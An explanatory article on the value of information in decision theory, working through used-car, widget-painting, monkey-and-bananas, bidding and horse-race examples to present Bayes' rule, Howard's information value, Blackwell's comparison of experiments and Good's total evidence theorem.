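# Information-providing actions: how agents weigh learning against acting when resources are limited

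## What is an information-providing action?

An information-providing action is one that an agent takes mainly to learn something, rather than to change something. Examples include ordering a blood test, asking for directions and trying out a new shop layout in a single branch. A goal-directed action is one that the agent takes for the change it makes, such as giving a drug, driving down the road or refitting every branch. Both kinds draw on the same time and money. A blood test uses hours and fees that could have gone into treatment, but it can spare a patient months of treatment for a disease they do not have. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to work out which effect is larger. It applies to anything that chooses among actions, including people, animals, robots and computer programs.

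### The parts of a decision

Buying a used car illustrates most of the theory. Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, describe a student who reads the advertisements, telephones some sellers, visits and drives a few of the cars, and perhaps pays a professional to examine one. Every step before the purchase is an information-providing action. The later steps take more time or money than the early ones, and at each stage the student has to decide when to move on to the next.

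In this example, which uses invented numbers, a car is either sound or has a failing gearbox. These two possibilities are the states. A state describes everything about the world that matters to the choice. The student's actions are to buy the car or to walk away. She does not know the state, so she gives each one a probability. Of every 100 cars like this one, 20 have a failing gearbox, so the probability is 0.8 that the car is sound and 0.2 that its gearbox is failing. These two probabilities make up her belief state.

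Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Suppose buying a sound car has a utility of 1,000 for her, buying a failing one has a utility of −2,000, and walking away has a utility of 0. The arithmetic is the same whichever kind of good these numbers measure. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) lists several possibilities, including a score that an experimenter sets, offspring in evolutionary biology, pleasure, and a summary of the agent's own preferences.

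The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Buying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 2,000 = 400, and walking away has 0. Standard decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, so she should buy. As Feldman and Sproull put it, choosing this way guarantees good strategies but not good outcomes, so she may still end up with a bad gearbox.

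Now let her drive the car first. Suppose that a failing gearbox slips noticeably on three drives out of four, and that she also thinks she feels a slip in one sound car out of ten. Among the 100 cars she would then feel a slip in 15 of the 20 failing ones and in 8 of the 80 sound ones. If she feels a slip, the probability of a failing gearbox is therefore 15/23, or about 0.65. If she feels none, it is 5/77, or about 0.06. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of an observation:

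P(state | observation) = P(observation | state) × P(state) / P(observation)

After a slip, the expected utility of buying falls to about −957, so she should not buy. After a smooth drive, it rises to about 805.

### Inspecting and painting

The test drive leaves the car as it was, but many actions both change something and reveal something. A planner (a program that works out which actions will reach a goal) has to distinguish the two effects. In 1994, Draper, Hanks and Weld proposed a representation that does this in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering*, and built a planner, C-BURIDAN, that uses it.

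Their example is a robot that has to paint a possibly flawed widget, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and then notify its supervisor. The robot can't detect flaws directly, but it has a sensor for blemishes, and at the start every flawed widget is also blemished. The robot's belief state assigns a probability of 0.3 to "flawed and blemished" and 0.7 to "neither".

The robot's two most important actions here are "inspect" and "paint". "Inspect" runs the sensor, which returns "bad" for 90% of blemished widgets, "ok" for the other 10%, and "ok" for every unblemished one. Inspecting does not change the widget. "Paint" succeeds 95% of the time, painting the widget and removing any blemish. Otherwise it has no effect. The robot gets no report on whether painting succeeded.

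Draper and colleagues give each action a list of possible consequences, each with a set of changes and a report. They call an action information-producing if it has more than one possible report, and causal if at least one of its consequences changes something. The robot learns nothing from an action with only one possible report, because it knows in advance what the report will be. "Inspect" is only information-producing, and "paint" is only causal. This distinction prevents confusing a plan that makes something true (painting the widget) with a plan that finds out whether it is true (checking for paint).

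An action can both produce information and change the world. "Photo-blemish" detects blemishes perfectly by taking a flash photograph, but it needs a charged battery, drains that battery, and lights up the room. An action is information-producing if it can yield information, but it is information-providing only if the agent takes it for that purpose. A robot that took the picture to light the room would still get the photograph, but it would not be taking an information-providing action. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, make a related point about software agents that search the web and call tools: an observer cannot tell an action's purpose from the action alone, and needs a record of which decision was pending and what the agent expected to learn.

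How much information an action provides also depends on when the agent takes it. If the robot inspects first and gets "bad", the widget is certainly blemished and therefore flawed. If it gets "ok", Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.3 to 0.03/0.73, or about 0.041. If the robot paints first, the paint hides the blemish but leaves the flaw, so the two are no longer linked. Draper and colleagues say that an inspection after painting gives no further information about the flaw. This is very slightly too strong, because the paint fails one time in twenty and a blemish can survive a failed coat. But an "ok" after painting only lowers the probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.29, and a "bad" is possible only if the paint has failed, which leaves part of the robot's goal unmet unless it paints again.

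### Why the value belongs to the plan

The robot needs a conditional plan, in which later steps depend on what earlier steps reveal. People make such plans all the time. Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies*, give the example of telling a driver to try one avenue and to use another if the first is blocked. In C-BURIDAN, each step has a condition based on earlier reports. The robot inspects and then paints. It ships only if the report was "ok", rejects only if it was "bad", and notifies the supervisor in either case.

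With paint that never fails, this plan succeeds with probability 0.97. It fails only when the widget is flawed and the sensor misses the flaw, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. With the less reliable paint, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9215. No plan without an inspection can succeed with probability above 0.7, because the robot can only assume that the widget is sound and ship it.

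If the plan keeps the inspection but drops the conditions, the robot inspects, paints and ships regardless of the report, and the chance of success is back to at most 0.7. The robot knows more than it did, but the knowledge doesn't change what happens to the widget. The same is true of the car. Before the cost of the drive, "Drive it, then buy it unless it slips" has an expected utility of 620, against 400 for buying at once, and the difference of 220 is the value of information. "Drive it, then buy it anyway" has an expected utility of 400 before that cost, the same as buying at once.

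*The Value of Information and Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes an agent that hears a report that people are leaving a building and must decide whether to call the fire department. Checking for smoke carries a penalty of 20 units and brings no reward of its own. The best plan still includes the check when there is a report, because the agent can use the result to decide whether to call. If the agent could hear the fire alarm for itself before deciding, the best plan would drop the smoke check, because the agent could base its decision on the alarm instead.

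Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, argues on more general grounds that agents should choose plans rather than single actions. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Carrying both metals at once may have the highest expected utility of any single trip, even though the load could damage the springs. If there is time, making two trips is better, and carrying the gold alone is reasonable only as part of that plan. Pollock concludes that classical decision theory, which ranks actions one at a time, is wrong.

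Accounting for information does not require that much. A defender of the classical theory can treat whole plans as the options, or value a first step by assuming that the best available steps will follow. On either approach, an observation has value only through the later choices it changes.

### Three things to learn from

An agent can learn from the world by running a sensor or driving a car, as in the examples so far, or by asking somebody. It can also learn by working out what follows from things it already knows, which takes time just as a test does. And it can rearrange the world to make that reasoning easier, as a tenant does by laying two leases side by side.

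An agent with unlimited powers of thought would still need the test drive, because thinking alone can't settle whether this particular gearbox is failing. But it would gain nothing from further calculation or from laying the leases side by side, because it would already have drawn every conclusion its evidence allows. Those last two kinds of learning are useful only to agents that think slowly or make mistakes, which includes all real agents.

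Liu and colleagues illustrate sensing with a Rubik's Cube. Rotating the whole cube, unlike turning one face, leaves the puzzle unchanged and reveals colours that the solver could not have deduced. Sorting alternatives or drawing a diagram, by contrast, adds no facts but makes the available ones easier to use. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio gave the name "epistemic action" to physical actions whose main function is to make the agent's own thinking faster, easier or more reliable. Liu and colleagues use the term more widely, for any action that improves the evidence for a later choice. They also include what they call probing, in which the agent changes the world slightly to see the response, for instance by wiring an unknown material into a circuit to find out whether it conducts.

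### What information costs and what it saves

In most real settings, limited time or other resources prevent an agent from doing all its observing and thinking before it acts, as Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) observe in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*. Jamroga and Tabatabaei, in *Accumulative Knowledge Under Bounded Resources*, list time, memory, money, space and special equipment among these resources. They describe a medical assistant in an area with few doctors, who has to find out whether a patient's disease is serious with a limited stock of test kits and before the patient's condition becomes critical. Resources do not all add up in the same way. Two tests run at the same time take only as long as the slower one, but they use up both kits. Energy, computation and the number of trials can also be limited. Argamon-Engelson et al. (1998) point out that when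 an agent will repeat a task only a limited number of times, it may waste effort by exploring places that do not help with that task.

Gathering information uses these resources, but the information can then save some of them. C-BURIDAN leaves most of this out, and Draper and colleagues say its main limitation is that it has no notion of plan cost. Feldman and Sproull had included costs seventeen years earlier, in a version of a classic planning puzzle. A hungry monkey must walk to a box, push it under bananas hanging from the ceiling, and climb up to eat them. Eating is worth 200. For the best-placed box, walking costs 13, pushing 36, climbing 20 and eating 5. The box is wooden with probability 0.8; otherwise it is cardboard and will not hold the monkey. The plan's expected utility is 0.8 × 126 − 0.2 × 69 = 87.

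The monkey can also test a box by thumping it from close by, which costs 10 and is always accurate, or by examining it from a distance, which costs 20 and is wrong one time in ten.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Use the best-placed box without a test | 87 |
| Walk to it, thump it, go on only if it is wooden | 88 |
| Examine it from a distance, go on only if it looks wooden | 69 |
| Examine it from a distance, then thump it as well | 63 |
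| Free and perfect test of each box, trying the next if one fails | 121 |

The second line shows both effects. The thump always takes 10 units of effort. In one case out of five it saves the monkey 56 units of pushing and climbing, an average of 11.2, so the plan comes out slightly ahead. The distant test takes twice as much effort as the thump, and its errors sometimes lead the monkey to reject a good box. With these numbers, the monkey does better to risk using the box than to test it from across the room.

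### Looking and acting on one scale

Feldman and Sproull then proposed a program that would repeatedly choose whichever of looking, planning further or acting had the greatest utility at that moment. They said the benefit of future planning was hard to quantify, so they used a rough upper limit. Moore (1985) took a logical approach in *A formal theory of knowledge and action*, where an agent with a plan must check that it has all the information the plan requires, as well as that the physical conditions hold.

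Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1993), in *Elements of a Utilitarian Theory of Knowledge and Action*, describe how agents under time pressure can choose between physical and exploratory actions. They represent an agent's knowledge as a set of branching time lines, with links that mark which situations are possible as far as the agent knows. Each kind of action changes this model in specific ways, so the agent can compute the expected utility of either and compare them. The better choice depends on what the agent knows and how urgent the situation is.

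A year later, in *An Architecture for Rationality*, Gmytrasiewicz (1994) pointed out that a difficulty remained because planning, learning and gathering information change the agent's state and do not aim to change the physical environment, where utility is easiest to measure. They help only by putting the agent in a better position for what it does next. Gmytrasiewicz considered a general account of this indirect effect an open challenge, and found it very hard even to begin one without assuming something about how the agent is built.

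Conditional plans partly solve this problem because they show which physical actions depend on an observation. But they still have to refer to the agent, because an observation's value depends on what the agent can do. For example, an inspection that raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.97 when a robot can either ship or reject has no value if the robot can only ship.

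## How is the value of a piece of information calculated?

The student's test drive of the used car was worth 220 to her before its cost. The full calculation has six steps.

1. Find the best choice available now. Buying has an expected utility of 400 and walking away has 0, so the best is 400.
2. List the possible observations and their probabilities. She feels a slip with probability 0.23 and no slip with probability 0.77.
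3. For each observation, revise the probabilities with Bayes' rule and find the best choice. After a slip she should walk away, for 0. After a smooth drive she should buy, for about 805.
4. Average these results, using the probabilities from step 2. This gives 0.23 × 0 + 0.77 × 805, or 620.
5. Subtract the result of step 1. The value of information is 620 − 400 = 220.
6. Subtract the cost of observing. If the drive takes up an afternoon that is worth 50 to her, its net value is 170.

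She does all of this before she gets into the car, so the probabilities in step 2 have to come from what she believes now. The six steps cover a single observation followed by a choice, and sequences of observations need a more complex calculation.

### Perfect and imperfect information

Write *a* for an action, *s* for a state and *x* for an observation, and let "max" mean the largest value that any action gives. Steps 1 to 5 then become:

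Value of sample information = Σₓ P(x) × maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) × U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

The word "sample" comes from statistics, where the observation is often a poll or a batch of test results, but the formula applies to any imperfect observation, including a test drive. The statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer brought the idea into general use in the 1960s, and their *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) remains the standard reference.

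Information is perfect if it is always correct, as Gross puts it in *Value of Information*, a set of lecture notes for engineers. The agent then learns the state itself and can pick the best action for it:

Value of perfect information = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

With perfect information, the student would buy every sound car and no failing one, for an expected utility of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. The value of perfect information is 800 − 400 = 400, and no mechanic's report on the gearbox can be worth more to her than that. The test drive is worth 220, a little over half of that maximum.

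Another calculation gives the same figure. The opportunity loss of an action is how much worse its result is than that of the best action for the true state. Buying has no opportunity loss if the car is sound and a loss of 2,000 if it is failing, which averages 400. Walking away has a loss of 1,000 if the car is sound and none if it is failing, which averages 800. The smaller average, 400, is the value of perfect information, because it is the loss expected from the best uninformed choice, and perfect information would remove all of it.

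Step 6 assumes that the agent can subtract the cost of observing from the utility of the final choice. Raiffa and Schlaifer devote part of their book to problems where this holds. In other problems, the cost changes how much the outcomes are worth. For example, a buyer who spends her last savings on an inspection may no longer be able to afford the car, so she has to include the cost inside U before averaging.

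### Howard's bidding problem

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, gave a worked example in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). A company is bidding for a contract, and the lowest bid wins. The company does not know its cost of doing the work, *p*, or the lowest rival bid, *r*. Howard assumed that *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that *r* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and that the two are independent. The company earns *b* − *p* if its bid *b* is below *r*, and nothing otherwise. It wants the highest expected profit, so profit takes the place of utility.

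With no further information, if the company bids b, it wins with probability (2 − b)/2 and earns b − 1/2 on average when it wins. Its expected profit is the product of the two. The best bid is 5/4, which wins with probability 3/8 and earns 3/4 on average when it wins, for an expected profit of 9/32, or 27/96.

If the company learns its own cost, *p*, before it bids, its best bid is 1 + *p*/2 and its expected profit is (2 − *p*)²/8. Averaging this profit over *p* from 0 to 1 gives 28/96.

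If the bidder can find out the rival bid *r* instead, it should bid just under *r* when *r* is above its average cost of 1/2, and otherwise stay out. When it bids, it earns *r* − 1/2 on average. Averaged over all values of *r* from 0 to 2, its expected profit is 54/96.

A company that knows both numbers bids just under *r* whenever *r* is above *p*, and earns the difference. That averages 56/96.

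| What the company knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5/4 | 27/96 | – |
| Its own cost | 1 + p/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just under r, if r is above 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just under r, if r is above p | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Knowing the rival bid doubles the expected profit and is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although the rival bid's range is only twice as wide. Howard explains that the company can do far more with knowledge of the rival bid. It can then decide whether to win, whereas knowing only its own cost would still leave it guessing what the rival will bid.

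The smaller figure is small because knowing its cost would change the company's bid only slightly. The best bid ranges from 1 to 3/2 depending on the cost, so a bid of 5/4 is never wrong by more than 1/4. The profit curve is almost flat near the best bid, so an error of *e* in the bid reduces profit by only e²/2. The average loss is 1/96.

Howard concluded that the company should not hire cost accountants or production experts to determine its cost unless they charge well under 1/96, because even perfect knowledge of the cost is worth no more than that. He compared perfect information to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine against which engineers measure real ones.

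### Why the values do not add up

Knowing the cost is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96, which is 1/96 more than the sum. Learning the cost is therefore worth 2/96 to a company that already knows the rival bid, twice as much as to one that does not. The cost and the rival bid are independent, so the company can learn nothing about one from the other, and the extra value comes entirely from how it can use them together.

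A company that knows only the rival bid sometimes wins a contract that costs more than it pays. It also sometimes turns down a contract because the rival bid is below 1/2, when it could have done the work for even less. Learning the cost as well prevents both mistakes, and preventing each one adds 1/96 to expected profit.

Howard attributes the advantage to the company never losing money once it knows both numbers, and says it could lose money when it knew only one. This is true if it knows only the rival bid, but not if it knows only its cost. A company that knows only its cost *p* bids 1 + *p*/2, which is always above *p*, so it never loses money.

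Two pieces of information can also be worth less or more together than the sum of their separate values. If two mechanics are both always right, either one is worth 400 to the student, but the two together are still worth only 400 because the second adds nothing. Information is worth more together when someone wins 100 for saying correctly whether two hidden coins show the same face. Seeing one coin is worth nothing, because the chance of a match is still one half, but seeing both is worth 50. An agent that values each observation separately would therefore pay for both mechanics and wouldn't look at either coin.

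### When a result would change the choice

The student should buy if the probability of a failing gearbox is below 1/3 and walk away if it is above. An observation is worth something to her only if at least one of its results would take her across that line. Suppose 30 of every 100 such cars have worn seats, and 9 of those 30 have a failing gearbox, compared with 11 of the other 70. Worn seats raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.30, and good seats lower it to about 0.16. She buys in either case, so checking the seats has no value. (For an agent who updates by Bayes' rule and is free to ignore what it learns, the value before costs cannot fall below zero.)

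The value therefore depends on what the agent believed beforehand. The next table gives the value of the test drive for different starting probabilities of a failing gearbox, with the utilities unchanged.

| Probability of failing, before the drive | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the test drive | 0 | 60 | 220 | 433 | 200 | 0 |
| Value of perfect information | 100 | 200 | 400 | 667 | 500 | 300 |

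She would buy at 0.05 even after feeling a slip, and she would walk away at 0.70 even after a smooth drive. The drive is worth the most at 1/3, where she has no preference between buying and walking away. It is worth less than half as much at 0.50, where she is most uncertain about the gearbox itself.

Starting probabilities are hard to state well. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe someone who gives the Democrats a 3/4 chance of winning more than half the vote in an election, and a 1/2 chance of winning more than 53%. A reliable poll of 100 voters then finds only 45 for the Democrats. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a Democratic majority should now be about 0.6, but this person might feel strongly that the poll has made the odds 3 to 1 against a majority. His stated probabilities give his original opinion as much weight as about 118 polled voters, while his reaction to the poll would be justified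 only if that opinion had the weight of 16. Raiffa and Schlaifer say he has weighed his earlier evidence in two contradictory ways and has to settle on one.

This affects what the poll is worth. If he is choosing which side of an even-money bet to take, a count of 45 leaves his choice unchanged under the first weighting and reverses it under the second. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend testing opinions against imagined samples before starting the analysis, and step 3 requires imagining those samples anyway.

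### Stakes and options

Doubling every utility doubles the value of every observation. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proves that rescaling an agent's utilities makes information more valuable if and only if the scale increases, and that repeating a decision also makes information more valuable. If the student were buying ten cars that either all had the same gearbox fault or all lacked it, a single drive would be worth 2,200 and would still take only one afternoon.

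Raising only one of the stakes can make the test drive worth more or make it worthless. If a failing car were twice as bad for her, at −4,000, buying at once would be no better than walking away, and the test drive would be worth 520. At −20,000, the drive would be worth nothing, because she would walk away even after a smooth drive, which still leaves a 6% chance that the car will fail.

Having more ways to respond does not always increase what an agent gains from learning. Whitmeyer shows this with the example of a doctor treating an injured hand. The hand may have a sprain, a fracture in which the bone has stayed in place, or a fracture in which it has moved. At first the doctor can do nothing or put on a cast. Then the insurer agrees to cover one more treatment.

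If the new treatment is surgery, it is best only when the doctor is confident that the bone has moved. She would otherwise have used a cast in all those cases. Surgery gives her a new reason to tell one fracture from another, and no information becomes less valuable to her. If the new treatment is a course of stretching and exercises, it is a reasonable compromise when she is unsure. It replaces doing nothing in some cases and the cast in others. Before, when she was torn between a sprain and a break, any evidence helped her. Now weak evidence is worthless, because she would prescribe the exercises whichever diagnosis it favored.

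Whitmeyer studies which changes make every source of information worth at least as much as before, whatever the agent initially believed. Adding one useful option does this if and only if the new option is best only at beliefs where one particular old option used to be best. The proof plots the agent's best expected utility as a curve over its possible beliefs. An observation can move the agent to any of several beliefs, which average to its initial belief, so the observation's value depends on how strongly the curve bends upward between them. Information becomes more valuable in this sense if and only if the new curve minus the old one is convex, meaning that it never bends downward.

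In the car example, suppose the seller offers a warranty, and buying with it has a utility of 700 if the car is sound and −200 if it is failing. Without a drive, buying with the warranty is the student's best choice, at 520. With a drive, she buys without the warranty if the drive is smooth and with it if the car slips, for an average of 646. The warranty leaves her better off but lowers the value of the drive from 220 to 126. If she had started with a probability of 0.05 that the car was failing, the warranty would have raised the value of the drive from 0 to 39, because she would now take the warranty after a slip. The warranty replaces some purchases without it and some refusals, so its effect on the value of the drive depends on her starting probability.

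In another version of the example, instead of the warranty, she has the option of taking the seller to court for hiding a fault, which is worth 400 if the gearbox is failing and −400 if it is sound. Going to court is her best option only when the probability of a failing gearbox is above 1/2, where she would otherwise have walked away. The drive's value rises from 220 to 248, and no other observation loses value.

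Removing options almost never makes all information more valuable. Whitmeyer proves that this can happen only if the removed options were all useless to begin with, or if the remaining options were all useless before the removal, so that the agent now faces a new problem. Removing one option may still make one observation more valuable to one agent, as withdrawing the warranty would for the student.

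### Bits and usefulness

Information theory measures information differently. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σₛ P(s) × log₂ P(s)

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of an observation is the entropy H before it minus the average H after it. This calculation does not include utilities. Howard objected that if losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, they carry the same information under this theory. In his own bidding problem, finding the rival bid to the nearest hundredth takes about 7.6 bits and finding the cost to the same precision takes about 6.6, yet knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost.

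The two measures can even rank a pair of questions in opposite orders. Suppose the student can ask one of these about the car:

- Is there a receipt for a new gearbox? Of every 100 cars, 35 of the 80 sound ones have a receipt, and none of the 20 failing ones do.
- Has the car's computer stored a gearbox fault code? It has in 5 of the 20 failing cars, and in none of the sound ones.

Asking about the receipt provides 0.143 bits on average, and asking about the code provides 0.124. But the receipt question is worth nothing to her, because even if there is no receipt, the probability of a failing gearbox rises only to 20/65, or about 0.31, and she still buys the car. A fault code would stop her from buying a car that is certain to fail. This happens one time in 20 and saves her 2,000, so asking about the code is worth 100.

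The receipt provides more bits because it often makes her much surer of something she was already willing to act on. Bits are still a reasonable guide when an agent does not yet know what decisions it will face, or cannot assign utilities to their outcomes.

Even without utilities, there is no single natural way to count information. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that for repeated trials that either succeed or fail, one could measure a sample equally well by its number of trials or its number of successes. They also warn against treating a low count as a sign of a vague opinion. In the standard formula for opinions about a success rate, shrinking the amount of prior information towards zero produces near-certainty that the rate is very close to 0 or very close to 1. A reasonable person would need a great deal of information before acting on such an opinion.

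### When one source is better for everyone

Some comparisons between sources do not depend on utilities. Suppose a friend drives the car for the student and reports whether it slipped, but gives the wrong answer one time in ten. The friend's report is worth 136 to her, compared with 220 for her own drive. No other buyer would prefer the friend's report either, because anyone who has driven the car could produce an equally unreliable report by misstating the result at random one time in ten.

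The statistician David Blackwell showed that this is the only way for one source to be at least as good as another for everyone. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, set out the comparison, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. Source A is at least as valuable as source B for every decision and every starting belief if and only if B is a garbled version of A. That means there are fixed probabilities G(y | x) of replacing A's result *x* with a result *y*, the same in every state, such that:

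P_B(y | s) = Σₓ G(y | x) × P_A(x | s)

If garbling A can produce B, whoever has A can garble it and then do whatever they would have done with B, so A cannot be worth less. If no such garbling exists, B is worth more for at least one decision, though this is harder to prove.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lesson, gives a third equivalent condition, which is that A lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as B does on every concave measure of uncertainty. These are the measures that no observation can raise on average. Entropy is one of them, so a source that is better for everyone always provides at least as many bits. But a source that provides more bits is not necessarily better for everyone, because entropy is only one of these measures.

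The student's three sources show that the ranking can easily fail. The next table adds two buyers with the same starting belief. The eager buyer gains 10,000 from a sound car and loses 2,000 on a failing one, while the wary buyer gains 1,000 or loses 20,000.

| | Test drive | Receipt | Fault code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0.241 | 0.143 | 0.124 |
| Value to the student | 220 | 0 | 100 |
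| Value to the eager buyer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Value to the wary buyer | 0 | 350 | 0 |

The drive provides the most bits of information, but only the student would choose it. The eager buyer will give up a car only if it is almost certain to fail, and a slip during the drive is not strong enough evidence of that. A smooth drive is also too weak to persuade the wary buyer, who will buy only if the car is almost certain to be sound. None of the three sources is a garbled version of another, so Blackwell's order does not rank any of them above the others.

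With two states, as here, the order depends on two kinds of error, rejecting a sound car and buying a failing one. To rank above B, A must let through no more failing cars than B at every rate of rejecting sound ones. In most pairs, each source is better at some rates and worse at others, so neither ranks above the other. With more states there are more kinds of error, and A must do at least as well as B on every possible trade-off among them.

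Blackwell also considered a weaker comparison, which requires A to be better only for decisions with a limited number of options. It can rank some pairs that the full comparison cannot, but it does not help with the car, because Blackwell proved that the two always agree when there are only two states.

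## Can free information ever make an agent worse off?

None of the observations in the student's search for a car had a negative value before its cost was subtracted, though checking the seats was worth nothing. In a 1967 note called *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, given some assumptions, the same holds for any agent that maximizes expected utility. Such an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation (one that takes no time, money or effort) before it chooses, and raises it if at least one possible result would change its choice.

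### Good's theorem

Let g(x, a) be the part of action *a*'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the agent would observe *x*:

g(x, a) = Σₛ P(s) × P(x | s) × U(a, s)

Adding g(x, a) over all possible observations gives the ordinary expected utility of *a*. An agent that chooses now has to take the same action in all these cases, so the most it can expect is maxₐ Σₓ g(x, a). An agent that observes first can take the best action for each observation, and expects Σₓ maxₐ g(x, a). For every *x*, the best action does at least as well as any single action fixed in advance, so the same is true of the totals:

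Σₓ maxₐ g(x, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₓ g(x, a)

The two sides are equal only if one action is best after every observation that could occur.

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth gives a small example. Horses A and B are equally likely to win a two-horse race. A bet on either horse wins 1 if that horse wins and loses 2 otherwise. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. A has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, and B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. An accurate weather forecast is free. The table gives g(x, a) for each action and each forecast.

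| | Rain | Sunshine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0.125 | −0.625 | −0.5 |
| Bet on B | −0.625 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action for each forecast | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Without the forecast, the gambler's best choice is not to bet, which yields 0. With it, the gambler bets on A if the forecast is rain and on B if it is sunshine, for an expected payoff of 0.25.

Leonard Savage had already proved a version of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage's explanation that "the person is free to ignore the observation". Free information can harm an agent that is not free to ignore it, whether because of its own later choices, other people's reactions or a regulator's rules.

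### The question behind the theorem

Good was answering a question that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes. On the logical conception of probability, a probability is a relation between a statement and some evidence, and the meanings of the two determine its value. For example, the statement that a horse called Eclipse will win has one probability given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others about the race. Both probabilities are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the fuller evidence.

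Good answered Ayer that acting on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility as acting on less. Ayer had asked about evidence a person already has, whereas Good's theorem is about evidence still to come. Good argued that consulting what one already knows is also an observation, like looking something up in a record, so the same proof applies.

Frank Ramsey had found this answer in the 1920s, in a two-page note published long after his death, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). He uses the same kind of curve as Whitmeyer, plotting the agent's best expected utility against its probability *p* for an unknown proposition, and proves that the curve bends upward. If a piece of knowledge would move *p* either up to *r* or down to *s*, its value is the gap at *p* between the curve and the straight line joining the curve's points at *r* and *s*. Ramsey assumed that the agent,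 unlike the student with her two options, can adjust its action by small degrees, so any change in *p* changes what it does.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. Torsell illustrates it with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins 30%, and the average coin 50%. If these are the only colours, 40% of the coins are red. Suppose someone can bet 1 on either side of each coin at even money. Without knowing the colours, she expects to break even. If she sees each coin's colour first, she bets on heads for red and tails for blue, and expects to gain 0.6 on each red coin and 0.4 on each blue one, or 48 over 100 tosses.

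Hosiasson gave this argument in two forms. One assumes that coins land heads exactly as often as expected from their probabilities, and concludes that the better-informed bettor actually wins more. The other drops that assumption and compares only the sums of expected gains. Torsell considers Hosiasson's reasoning substantially similar to Good's, although Hosiasson proved the result only for a particular series of bets.

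### What the proof assumes

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists the theorem's assumptions and gives an example of how each can fail. One assumption is that observing does not affect the state of the world or the available actions. It fails in an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it beforehand to make sure it is dry, so he can't use it when the moment comes.

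The agent must also be certain that it will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. Finally, the agent must be certain that it will choose the best action afterwards. A compulsive loser, who updates correctly but then picks the worst action, would do better not to look.

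Neth stresses that these last two assumptions are about certainty and not about performance. A person who always updates correctly may still doubt that she will do so next time. She might have a stroke, for example, and Neth argues that rationality cannot require her to be certain of an empirical fact about her own future. Suppose that the gambler in the horse race thinks there is a probability *q* that she will take the forecast the wrong way round and back the wrong horse. A bet on the wrong horse has an expected payoff of −1.25, so the forecast is worth:

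0.25 × (1 − q) − 1.25 × q = 0.25 − 1.5q

This is negative if *q* is above 1/6. She should then refuse the forecast, even if she would in fact have interpreted it correctly.

Neth's argument for allowing such doubts is persuasive, but a doubt makes the forecast harmful only if it is large enough. If *q* is 0.05, the forecast is still worth 0.175. The gambler can also protect herself by writing down in advance which horse to back for each possible forecast, if she trusts herself to follow the note.

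### Learning without a definite report

Real observations are often less definite than "slip" or "no slip". The student might finish her drive only 70% sure that she had felt a slip. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, in which she keeps her probabilities of a failing gearbox given a slip and given no slip, and weights them by her new probabilities of a slip and no slip. This gives 0.7 × 15/23 + 0.3 × 5/77, or about 0.48, so she walks away. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that Good's result also holds for an agent who updates by Jeffrey's rule.

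Skyrms extends the theorem to almost any change of belief. The agent need not be able to describe what it will observe, and it may only be going to think. What it needs is a form of trust in its future beliefs, which Skyrms calls condition M:

P(q | final probabilities = p*) = p*(q)

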